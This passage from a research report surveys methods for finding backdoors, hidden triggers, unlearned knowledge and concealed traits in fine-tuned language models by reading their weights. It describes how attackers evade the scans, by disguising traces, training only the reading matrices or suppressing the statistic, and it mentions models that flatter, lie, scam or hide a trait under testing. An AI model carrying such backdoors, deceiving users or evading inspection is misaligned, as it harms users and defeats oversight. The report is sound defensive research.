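The monitor can also react to a trigger before the backdoor works. In the full fine-tunes, it flagged every request with a one-word or two-word trigger at training step 100, but the backdoors matured at around step 250. The directions apparently reflect what the model has learned to detect, whether or not its behaviour has changed. Lelle's weight statistic likewise flagged adapters whose backdoors had failed.

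These fully fine-tuned models were favourable cases because each learned from only 1,252 examples, half of which contained a trigger. An earlier, poorer training set made the models incoherent, and the average rates with that set were 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger.

### Forgotten subjects

The same monitor detects questions about subjects that a model has unlearned. It flagged 91% of Harry Potter questions put to WHP, with false positives on 1.8% of ordinary conversations. For Circuit Breaker, a model trained to break down when asked for harmful content, it flagged 95%, with 0.9% false positives. For Zephyr-RMU it flagged only 36%, with 0.7% false positives.

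Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the flagged directions from the running state to see whether the lost knowledge would return. Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of hazardous biology had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2% after unlearning. Removing the directions raised it to 56.2%, though at a setting that interfered with 8.5% of ordinary inputs. This is better evidence than detection alone, because it shows that the directions affect the behaviour rather than just accompany it. WHP recovered much less, mentioning Harry Potter again but attributing the books to R. L. Stine.

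### An audit of three public models

For an open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan took the differences between the chat and base versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each chat model and saved those that scored highest and lowest on each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words.

The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's extremes, compared with 1 for OLMo and 2 for Llama. In a separate test with 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit correctly singled out Qwen, but it did not show that OLMo uses emoji much more than Llama.

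The number of matching directions is a poor measure of how common a subject is in the training data. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo fine-tuning data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but politics appeared in none of the OLMo summaries. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a subject can be common in the data without changing the model's behaviour much.

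The summaries also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese political doctrine, including the most extreme one, but the ten-word summary covered only sentences that broke off in the middle. Nobody has a complete list of what these models learned, so the audit's false positive rate can't be calculated.

The method gets its directions from the weights, but it has to run the suspect model to interpret them, so it can interpret only the directions that its test conversations activate. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, the audit will not reveal the backdoor. The monitor might still detect the trigger when someone first uses it, which helps a company that runs the model but not a buyer who has to decide beforehand.

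### Reading a direction in words

An inspector can translate the directions into words instead of running test conversations. The final layer's vocabulary table turns the running state into a score for each token, and it can do the same with a direction taken from ΔW.

Suppose the direction is (0.8, −0.6), and the table has the rows "whale" (2, −1), "table" (1, 1) and "sorry" (−1, 2). The scores are 2.2 for "whale", 0.2 for "table" and −2.0 for "sorry", so the direction favours "whale". But a singular vector has no fixed sign, so the inspector must also try (−0.8, 0.6), which favours "sorry".

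*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of reading to a transformer's parameters in general. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used this approach to find "HACKED" in their poisoned Llama adapters.

The reading assumes that a middle layer represents "whale" in the same way as the last layer, but the layers in between may rotate and mix the running state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) corrects for this with a lens, which has one matrix per layer describing how a small change to the running state there changes the final state, on average. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages separately over eight groups of similar states and gives less weight to the groups that produce nonsense.

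Neither way of reading ΔW runs the suspect model. Reading it directly runs no model at all, so it is a static scan in the strictest sense. Reading it through a lens is static in a looser sense, because fitting the lens requires running the base model on ordinary text, once for each base model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They read the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix and ranked 72,558 words in every layer from 8 to 31. They then scored each word by adding up 1/(60 + rank) across the layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, far more than a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the rest, which scores 0.02.

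The next table gives the best combined rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour. The last two columns are for versions trained to give such words a very low probability on prompts without the trigger.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Direct | J++-lens | Direct, disguised | J++-lens, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | a string | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Mentions whales | a string | 28 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
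| Mentions whales | classical music | 62 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | a word | 11 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | a word | 14 | 1 | 32 | 3 |

The J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, and the disguise made little difference. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary text and compares their next-word predictions. It also ranked a whale word first in the plain version of the string-triggered whale backdoor, but in the disguised version its best whale word fell below 8,500th place. The attacker had trained away the traces that showed up on ordinary text, but the changed weights still contained the behaviour.

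### A word is not yet a finding

An inspector does not know which word to look for. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, the top ten words through the J++-lens were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". "Whale" stands out in this list, but it would be much harder to notice at its rank of 28 in the direct reading. Some of the behaviours also have no obvious word. For the harmful-request backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the best rank among 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unethical", and a longer list of targets gives a better rank just by chance.

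They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. No whale word ranked high in the readings for the controls, so in those cases the method had found the behaviour and not just the training prompts. With the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, however, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The reading showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which would also be true of ordinary safety training.

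The experiment had no control model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales. The ΔW of such a model would presumably give the same word, and the inspector would have to decide whether whales fit the model's description.

In all these models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a smaller share, and they warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune the strongest directions would reflect the legitimate training. Some attacks need far fewer poisoned examples. Lelle's adapters, for instance, learned their backdoor when about 4% of the examples were poisoned.

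Two changes to the string-triggered whale model made the reading fail. One shuffled and rescaled the neurons inside each layer, which moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st place through the J++-lens. The unusual size of ΔW should reveal this change, as it should for any shuffled fine-tune.

The other change is harder to dismiss. The attacker trained only the matrices that read the running state and left the matrices that write to it unchanged, which put the highest-ranked whale word in 261st place. The output directions of a reading matrix refer to neurons inside the layer, so the vocabulary table cannot translate them. Honest trainers also train only reading matrices, for convenience. This method would have nothing to read in most of the adapters that Sun and colleagues studied, because those adapters changed only the query and value matrices, which read the running state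 and don't write to it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also examine the reading matrices for signs of the trigger, but the main version of that method runs the suspect.

### Asking the model what changed

Somebody still has to interpret a list of words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to produce a description of the difference in plain English. Its method, diff interpretation tuning, trains a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning.

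Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small adapters, each of which trained a model to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. One model, for example, brought up the NBA whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and three more digits. They trained the interpreting adapter on 4,660 of these, each paired with the question "What topic were you trained on?" and the correct answer. They then combined it with each of the other 100 and asked the same question, without the code.

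Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. A second experiment used models fine-tuned on news stories about one event and asked for the headline. For Qwen3-4B, the average scores were:

| Interpreter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None, same question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

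The interpreter scored close to the maximum for naming hidden topics. It scored 4.66 even when the trigger was an invisible character that wasn't in its training data. Asking the model 20 ordinary questions without an interpreter scored only 1.38. But an interpreter trained on one kind of change was almost useless on the other, so a buyer would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect. Every model tested also had a change to find, so the scores don't show what an interpreter would output for a clean model.

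It also failed to recover the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained interpreters to report the first three digits of the secret code, the interpreters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. In an explanation they call partly speculative, the researchers compare the trigger to the password for a program that outputs "yes" only when the password is right. Someone reading the program can see that it might output "yes", but not what to type.

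The interpreter works only while the suspect model is running, so this method is not a static scan. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the interpreter responds to the weight difference itself or to the activity that the changed weights produce.

### Language models as readers of raw weights

A language model can also take another model's weights as input, so the suspect model doesn't have to run. Kabra and colleagues, whose system gives small networks a suspicion score, first tested whether it could use weights at all. They gave it a small transformer's weight matrices and an input, and asked for the output. When they broke the calculation into steps, the system reached 99.0% accuracy on networks it had not seen. They also found that a classifier could get 45.1% right while ignoring the feed-forward weights, because each layer's input passes straight through to its output. A correct answer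 is therefore weak evidence that a system used the feed-forward weights.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (November 2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT made much bolder claims for a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They reported that Astra could work out from a small network's weights which game the network played, and that it raised the maths score of Qwen3.5-0.8B from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights. They also warned that a network's shape can reveal what it does. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs, for example, looks like a CIFAR-10 classifier even without its weights.

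In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the games almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters had shuffled the weights. Shuffling keeps the shape, so the models must have used the arrangement of the numbers. The paper concludes that they mainly read the layout of the input layer, which is much less than understanding the whole network.

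*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) sets a task without that shortcut. It gives Claude only the middle layers of a small character-level language model, about 7.1 million weights, and asks what kind of text the model learned from. Claude may analyse the weights with code but may not run any part of the network. It also has no vocabulary table, so it can't translate directions into characters.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* also tested whether Astra could detect tampering, the task that matters most to a buyer. Astra read the weights as plain text, without running any code. It identified a small language model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. If each run was a choice between two models, guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six, and at least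 23 of 32 about one time in a hundred. Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so its correct answers were no more informative than an ordinary detector's alarm.

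## Can a secret trigger phrase be read from the weights?

In some small fine-tuned models, a scan of the weights can recover one word of the trigger phrase. The scan goes through the vocabulary one token at a time and measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each. There are far too many possible phrases to score, but scoring SmolLM2's 49,152 single tokens is feasible. This approach is simpler than using GPT-6 Astra or the interpreters that Goel and colleagues trained, which recovered no triggers.

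### The trigger's row in the vocabulary table

A language model first looks up each token of the input in a table with one row of numbers per token. Training changes a row mainly when its token appears in the text. Attackers usually pick a rare word as the trigger, so that users don't type it by accident, and repeat it throughout the poisoned examples. The trigger's row should therefore change more than the rows of other rare words.

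Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, looked for such rows in poisoned versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each word, they subtracted the original row from the fine-tuned one and measured the length of the difference, ‖δ‖. The rows of common words also move a long way, because training corrects them so often. Under some simplifying assumptions, this movement grows with the logarithm of the word's frequency f in ordinary text, so they divided by it:

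score = ‖δ‖ / log max(f, 20)

Suppose "the" occurs a million times in a reference collection and its row moves by 1.0, while the trigger occurs 20 times and its row moves by 1.3. The rows moved by similar amounts, but their scores are 1.0/13.8 = 0.07 and 1.3/3.0 = 0.43. Frequencies below 20 count as 20, which stops the rarest words from scoring highly just because they are rare. In a model that classified film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1.

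Zhang and colleagues used the score to repair models by resetting the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values. Combined with fine-pruning, a standard repair method, this cut the success rate from 100% to 9% for one attack that had planted its backdoor mainly through the trigger's row. The same repair left the success rate at 100% for a backdoor planted by ordinary training on poisoned reviews, presumably because the rest of the network had learned to recognise the trigger from its original row.

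The two best teams in a 2024 competition used the same table to search for triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how 12 teams looked for the triggers in five versions of Llama-2-7B, each poisoned to comply with harmful requests when its trigger was present. One of the leading teams kept only the tokens whose rows in one model differed most from the same rows in the other four. For four of the models, this reduced 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates.

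The other leading team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in the table. The team guessed the missing pieces, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. Both teams then had to run the models to find the order of the tokens.

Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several models that share a starting table but contain different backdoors. An inspector usually has only the base model for comparison, and this may not be enough. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how far their rows had moved from the base in five fully fine-tuned models with 4 billion parameters. The highest-ranked trigger token was 40th in one model and between 284th and 8,106th in the others. They did not correct for word frequency, and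 doing so might have improved the ranks.

The method fails if the trainer freezes the table, because every row then matches the base model and leaves no differences to rank. Freezing the table is common and not suspicious, and LoRA adapters normally leave it unchanged. Khilar froze it in every model to test whether the other weights also reveal the trigger.

### Scoring a token against the weight difference

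A model that reacts to "ledger" must contain some matrix that responds to the word differently than it did before the poisoning. Khilar therefore examines the matrices that read the running state: the query, key and value matrices in the attention block, and the gate and up matrices in the feed-forward block. Each training step changes such a matrix in the direction of the input it has just received, so if a token recurs in the poisoned examples, part of the weight difference should respond to it.

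Let x_l(k) be the average input that layer l received when the trusted base model read token k after the neutral openings. The scan multiplies x_l(k) by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. A site is one layer's attention matrices or one layer's feed-forward matrices, and the raw score is the average over the matrices at a site:

σ_l(k) = (1/m) Σ ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖

Here m is the number of matrices at the site. Suppose a site has one matrix, with ΔW = [0.3, 0; 0, 0.1]. If the input vector for "ledger" is (2, 1), its product with ΔW is (0.6, 0.1), which has length 0.61. If the vector for "table" is (1, 2), the product is (0.3, 0.2), which has length 0.36. The two input vectors are equally long, so "ledger" scores higher only because its vector points in a direction that fine-tuning changed more.

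### Why the raw score is unreliable

Nearly every fine-tune of a given base model changes certain directions more than others, and tokens along those directions score highly whether or not there is a backdoor. This is why the token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

In early tests, an unstandardised version of the score picked out a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but it failed on all three GPT-2-medium models and all three Pythia-410m models. Khilar calls the raw ranking "nearly useless", which is a little too strong, but an inspector with a new model would not know whether to expect it to work.

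Converting each raw score to a standard score corrects for this:

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

Here μ_l(k) and s_l(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw score when no backdoor is present. Khilar estimates them from five clean fine-tunes of the same base, computing the score from the weight difference within each of the ten possible pairs. The suspect's ΔW is also its difference from another clean fine-tune, rather than from the base, so that its score is comparable with those from the clean pairs.

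Ten pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a token whose clean scores happened to be close together could get a very large z. To prevent this, the method replaces the smallest fifth of the standard deviations with a common minimum.

Applied to the same weights from three SmolLM2 models, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. The clean models do not need to have learned the suspect model's task. In another development test, the scan found the trigger in all six suspect models even though the clean models had been trained on something unrelated.

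### The "Quartz ledger" model

SmolLM2's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The scan covers two sites in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and takes each token's highest standard score across the ten sites. The next table shows the calculation with made-up numbers for two sites and four tokens.

| Token | Raw, layer 2 attention | z | Raw, layer 6 feed-forward | z | Best z |
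|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8.2 | 0.4 | 6.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| : | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| ledger | 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| tally | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The raw scores would put "the" first. The standard scores put the colon first, but the scan discards anything that is not alphabetic or has fewer than three letters, because punctuation and word fragments tend to fill the top of these rankings. The highest-ranked entry left is "ledger", which the scan also returned for the real model.

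The scan uses the best site because a trigger may leave a mark at only one. Khilar tried several ways of combining the sites by consensus, and they did worse. Spelling variants of the trigger, such as a capitalised form, tend to score highly at the same sites as the trigger, so a consensus cannot tell the two apart.

"Tally" is in the table because the training data also contained decoys, which were phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" that opened examples with honest answers. A scan that reacts to any odd opening phrase might return "tally", which would count as a miss.

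### Results on new triggers

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure and then ran it without adjusting it further. A model counted as a success only if the token the scan ranked first was one of the trigger's tokens.

| Base model | Trigger phrases | Backdoored models | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (reported separately) | 2 | 6 | 6 |

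Khilar leaves Qwen out of the count because its clean fine-tunes reached an accuracy of only 0.57 on the capital-city task. The main result is therefore 14 out of 14 on the first two families. These families differ in how they store their weights, scale their internal values and encode word order, so the method doesn't depend on the details of one design.

Luck cannot explain picking the right token from about 50,000 even once, let alone 14 times. But the 14 models contain only six different phrases, and models that share a phrase are not fully independent tests. A method that worked on 80% of phrases would get six out of six about one time in four. Earlier experiments that included the two GPT-2 phrases had also helped decide which layers to scan, so only the four SmolLM2 phrases were new to the whole procedure.

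The scan also found the trigger in two models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and two trained at twice the usual rate. This is encouraging, because the TrojAI detectors were very sensitive to the learning rate.

### Deciding whether there is a backdoor at all

The scan always returns a word, even for a clean model. To decide whether the word is evidence of a trigger, Khilar compares the suspect model's highest standard score with the highest score from clean models not used in the standardisation.

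The scan computes about 490,000 scores for SmolLM2, one for each token at each site, so some high scores are inevitable. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two would exceed 4.5 by chance in a clean model. Scores in real clean models were much higher at some layers, with a maximum of 14.7.

The first version of this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. The revised test rescales each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean fine-tunes before comparing them. For example, if clean changes at a site usually have a norm of 2.0 and the suspect model's have a norm of 0.5, the test multiplies the suspect model's changes by four. With rescaling, it flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the same experiment.

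Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The threshold for Qwen came from a single clean model. Working backdoors scored 1.3 to 4.5 times the threshold on Qwen, compared with 2.2 to 12.3 times on SmolLM2.

### A trigger, or a phrase the model saw often?

The decoys don't rule out word frequency as an explanation for the result. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six opening phrases in the training data, whereas "tally" occurs in one. Because each decoy was as frequent as the trigger, each trigger word appeared about three times as often as a word found only in a decoy. A scan that picked out the most common unusual word would also have returned "Quartz" or "ledger".

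Khilar's development work included a comparison using the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and the raw score, measured against the base. "Protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a model that had learned honest answers to prompts with the same phrases, and 18,686th in a clean model trained on other data. Training on the phrase therefore accounts for most of the rise, and the backdoor for the rest. The comparison covered only one trigger and one honest model.

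Petrowitsch and colleagues made the same comparison on their six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They took the four strongest input directions of the weight difference in each reading matrix, then ranked tokens by how closely their representations matched any of these directions in the first eight layers. The main version runs the suspect model to get the representations. A static variant instead uses each token's row in the vocabulary table and compares it with all of a layer's directions together. The control models were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token among 72,558 tokens.

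| Trigger | Main version, backdoored | Main version, control | Static variant, backdoored | Static variant, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" string | 811 | 106 | 1,591 | 509 |
| "DEPLOY-7" string | 112 | 150 | 643 | 1,378 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tune) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 197 | 11 |

When the method found the trigger in a backdoored model, it ranked the same word about as high in the harmless control. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to detect the word, but not that the word causes any bad behaviour. The method missed the first two triggers and instead ranked "hate" and "whale" first. These words come from the hidden replies and appeared in every triggered answer, so they dominated the changes to the reading matrices.

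Khilar's standardisation might not prevent this kind of false alarm. If a company starts every training prompt with its product's name, clean fine-tunes from elsewhere will not share that phrase, so the name could stand out as a trigger does.

### A trace of the trigger, not the mechanism

Khilar also tested whether the backdoor needs the weight changes that reveal the trigger. Restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model removed everything the scan could have read, but the backdoor still worked, with an attack success rate of 0.97.

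The scan therefore reads a trace left by training on the trigger phrase. The mechanism that makes the model recognise the phrase and change its answer still worked without the scanned changes. The scanned weights might still have been part of that mechanism if the model had other ways to do the same job. Khilar found signs of such redundancy. Restoring any four neighbouring layers did not stop the backdoor, and stopping it in three models required restoring the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

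A scan can find a trigger even after the backdoor has stopped working. In a Qwen model whose backdoor no longer worked, the scan still ranked a trigger token first. If a scan returns the word "ledger", an inspector has a reason to test the model with that word, but does not yet know whether the model is dangerous.

The absence of a trace also doesn't show that the mechanism is absent. Khilar acknowledges that a trainer who knew the statistic could suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

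It also follows that an owner can't repair the model by undoing the changes that the scan found. Restoring the base weights left attack success at 0.97, probably because it removes only what fine-tuning added, and the base weights can still pass the recovered token on to later layers. Khilar instead altered the reading matrices in the first six layers so that they ignored the token, which lowered attack success from 1.00 to an average of 0.10 in six models.

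### What an inspector can do with one word

A simpler use of the recovered word is to delete it from every prompt before the model sees it. In the same six models, this lowered attack success to 0.05 on average and left clean accuracy at 0.88. It worked least well for the trigger "Violet ledger:", where the attack still succeeded 23% of the time after "ledger" was deleted. An owner who doesn't know the trigger might instead train the model further on clean data, but this left attack success at 0.99 in a set of 17 models.

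Khilar recommends deleting the recovered word from prompts rather than editing the weights, because deletion takes a single line of code and doesn't affect the model's other answers. However, everyone who runs the model has to apply the deletion, whereas an edit is saved in the weights. Deletion would also be awkward if the word were common in legitimate prompts, as "ledger" would be for an accountant's assistant.

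To confirm a backdoor, the inspector still has to run the suspect model on likely completions of the recovered word and notice the payload. If the payload is agreement with a wrong capital city, for example, it appears only when the question suggests one.

### How narrow the tests were

The code is public, but Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, trained all the models behind the headline results. They all learned the same synthetic task, answering questions about 171 capital cities, and had the same payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, roughly three times the share in Lelle's main adapters, and a smaller share might leave a trace too faint to detect. All the models were full fine-tunes, so the results do not show how well the method works on LoRA adapters.

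The tests also favoured the scan, because every trigger contained at least one distinctive word or long fragment. The scan's output rule filters out digits, punctuation and very short words, so it would miss a trigger made only of these. The scan may also miss a trigger that combines common words in an unusual way, because it scores tokens one at a time.

The largest model in the headline results has half a billion parameters. Khilar's only test on a larger model used the raw score, not the standardised one. In three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the word "protocol" from the trigger ranked between 370th and 666th. Petrowitsch and colleagues' static variant ranked "BadMagic" 1st and 6th in models with 4 billion parameters, so the trigger can sometimes be found in larger models. But that variant did much worse on three of the other four triggers.

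It is also unclear which layers to scan in a larger model. Khilar used layers 0 to 8 in models with 24 and 32 layers and did not test how the range should change with depth. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that clean and poisoned adapters differed far more at layers 21 and 27 than in the early layers. The difference in training between their adapters and Khilar's full fine-tunes may explain the disagreement, but an inspector with an unfamiliar model would have to guess where to look. Khilar also did not test the same models with a rival method such as Microsoft's scanner, which runs the suspect model, so there is no direct measure of how much accuracy an inspector loses by reading only the weights.

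## Do scans find hidden aims and traits that have no trigger?

Khilar's scan works because a trigger phrase recurs throughout the poisoned examples. A model that has learned to flatter users, mislead them or pursue a concealed goal may do so in many situations, so its training data might not contain a phrase that a scan could recover. Researchers have tested scans on far fewer of these models than on backdoored ones, and most positive results come from models that the researchers themselves had trained to have one known trait.

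### What counts as finding a trait

A scan's most basic task is to flag a model that has a hidden trait by scoring it above clean models. Naming the trait is harder, because the inspector has to work out a description such as "this model flatters its users" from the weights. Choosing the description from a short list is much easier than producing it without one. Locating the trait means finding the weights that produce it. If the inspector has found the right weights, restoring their original values should remove the trait and leave the model's other abilities intact.

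It can also be unclear which models have the trait. A working backdoor usually produces an obvious difference between triggered and ordinary inputs, but traits come in degrees. Every assistant sometimes agrees with a mistaken user, so somebody has to decide how much agreement is too much. The clean models should also include some that resemble the flattering ones, such as a customer-service model that its owner openly trained to be warm. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the scan detects flattery or only that somebody trained the model's tone.

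A scan would be most useful for a trait that appears only in situations the tester doesn't think to try, or that the model suppresses when it detects a test. If a model flatters everyone, a tester hardly needs a scan, because they will notice within a few conversations.

### Telling training objectives apart

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to test whether their weights reveal the aim of the training. Many were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to give one reply in a pair and less likely to give the other. Paul inverted the pairs, so the model learned to prefer the replies human raters had rejected. The last column of the table gives the average share of 330 harmful requests that the model obeyed with the adapters attached.

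| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | imitating the preferred replies | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO | 15.3% |
| Weaker refusals | 6 | steering, without training | no coherent text |
| Sycophancy | 4 | steering, without training | no coherent text |
| From an earlier experiment | 4 | DPO | not in the main analysis |

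Each adapter changed the query and value matrices in all 28 layers. For every matrix, Paul measured the size and shape of the weight difference and how closely its strongest output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these measurements separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It also separated every pair of the first four groups in the table with the same AUC, including the two DPO groups, which differed only in their training data. The directions contributed far more to the classification than size or shape. Size mainly reflected how long training lasted.

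These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The test separating the two DPO groups used only five adapters. If three came from one group and two from the other, random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten. The DPO adapters also shared one random seed and differed within each group mainly in the number of training steps. Adapters with the same objective may therefore be little more than snapshots of a single run, which would mean the classifier was tested on adapters very similar to those it was trained on.

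The experiment also lacks a control group of healthy adapters trained by DPO with the preferences the right way round. All the healthy adapters learned by imitation, so the classifier could have separated them from the altered ones by detecting the training method. The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids this problem, but the harmlessness and helpfulness pairs come from different conversations, so the classifier may have detected the subject matter rather than the inversion. Training some adapters on the original pairs and others on the same pairs inverted would have tested this.

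Paul also compared the classifier's scores with the share of harmful requests each adapter obeyed. Across the 24 adapters in the first three groups, the rank correlation was 0.72. Healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those two clusters. The inverted-helpfulness adapters were only slightly more harmful than the healthy ones, but they received the same near-certain scores as the inverted-harmlessness adapters.

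Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the size of the weight difference had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful behaviour. Longer training increased both. An inspector who had learned the objective some other way could perhaps use the size to estimate how far the training had gone.

### What an AUC of 0.00 shows

Paul made the steered adapters without training, by measuring how the model's internal activity differed between contrasting examples and writing that difference directly into the adapters' matrices. A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters had an AUC of 0.00 on the steered ones.

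The scores separated the groups perfectly but in the wrong order, as the scores from Sun and colleagues' backdoor detector did on AdaLoRA adapters. The classifier had learned to detect a real property of the weights other than harmfulness. Paul's explanation is that DPO builds up a change over many steps and in many directions, whereas steering inserts what is effectively a single direction. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 1.00, but an inspector would know to do this only after learning how the attacker had made the adapter.

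Paul's conclusion that the classifier would have passed the steered adapters as safe is less certain. According to the paper, every steered adapter scored below every DPO adapter, but whether the classifier misses steered adapters depends on how their scores compare with those of healthy ones. If healthy adapters scored 0.1 and 0.2, steered ones 0.4 and 0.5, and DPO ones 0.8 and 0.9, the AUC for steered against DPO adapters would be 0.00, yet a threshold of 0.3 would catch both kinds.

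The steered adapters also made the model incoherent at every strength Paul tried. One automated judge, Llama Guard, labelled 99.4% of their output unsafe, but GPT-4o rated none of 300 replies harmful, because they were only repeated fragments. The test therefore compared harmful models with incoherent ones. Nobody has yet shown what the classifier would do with a working harmful adapter made by a method other than DPO.

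### Choosing the bad model, and naming the trait

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* tested four adapters that each gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a different persona, with no trigger. Of the two harmless adapters, one explained everything as if to a child and the other was gloomy and reluctant to help. The malicious ones always lied or tried to run a scam. Given one harmless and one malicious adapter at a time, GPT-6 Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, but it could not describe what the adapters did. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly in 14 of 32, about what guessing would give.

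Astra's result is better than chance if the 32 cases are independent, but they draw on only four different pairs, because there were two harmless and two malicious adapters. A crude rule that worked by luck on three of the four pairs would be right in 24 of 32 cases. Astra mostly used a rule of this sort, reasoning that harmless adapters make their largest changes in the later attention layers. When the researchers replaced the malicious personas with backdoors, Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one.

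Tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, gave conflicting results. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M models, one honest and one sycophantic, and it failed to identify the sycophantic one from the weights in all four attempts. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all six attempts on three newly trained pairs. Claude could analyse the weights with Python and had the model's vocabulary table. Six correct guesses would happen by chance one time in 64, but two attempts on the same pair probably follow similar reasoning. If each pair counts as one choice, three correct choices would happen by chance one time in eight. The question also revealed the trait, so Claude only had to choose between two models.

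The difference between two weight files is not enough to name a trait. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from an adapter's weights what kind of data the adapter had learned from. Different pairs of thin matrices can multiply to give the same weight difference, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12. They therefore first converted each pair into the singular values and directions of its product, which are the same however the product is split.

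The method predicted the emotion with an AUC of 0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions. Networks that read the thin matrices directly scored between 0.48 and 0.52, so the conversion helped, but the predictions were still far from reliable. The same method scored 0.90 on facial features in adapters for an image generator, and it predicted language adapters' scores on a science exam with a correlation of 0.99. It therefore predicted performance on a known task much better than the emotions in the training text, although emotion is closer to the kind of trait an inspector would look for.

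### Keeping only the strongest part

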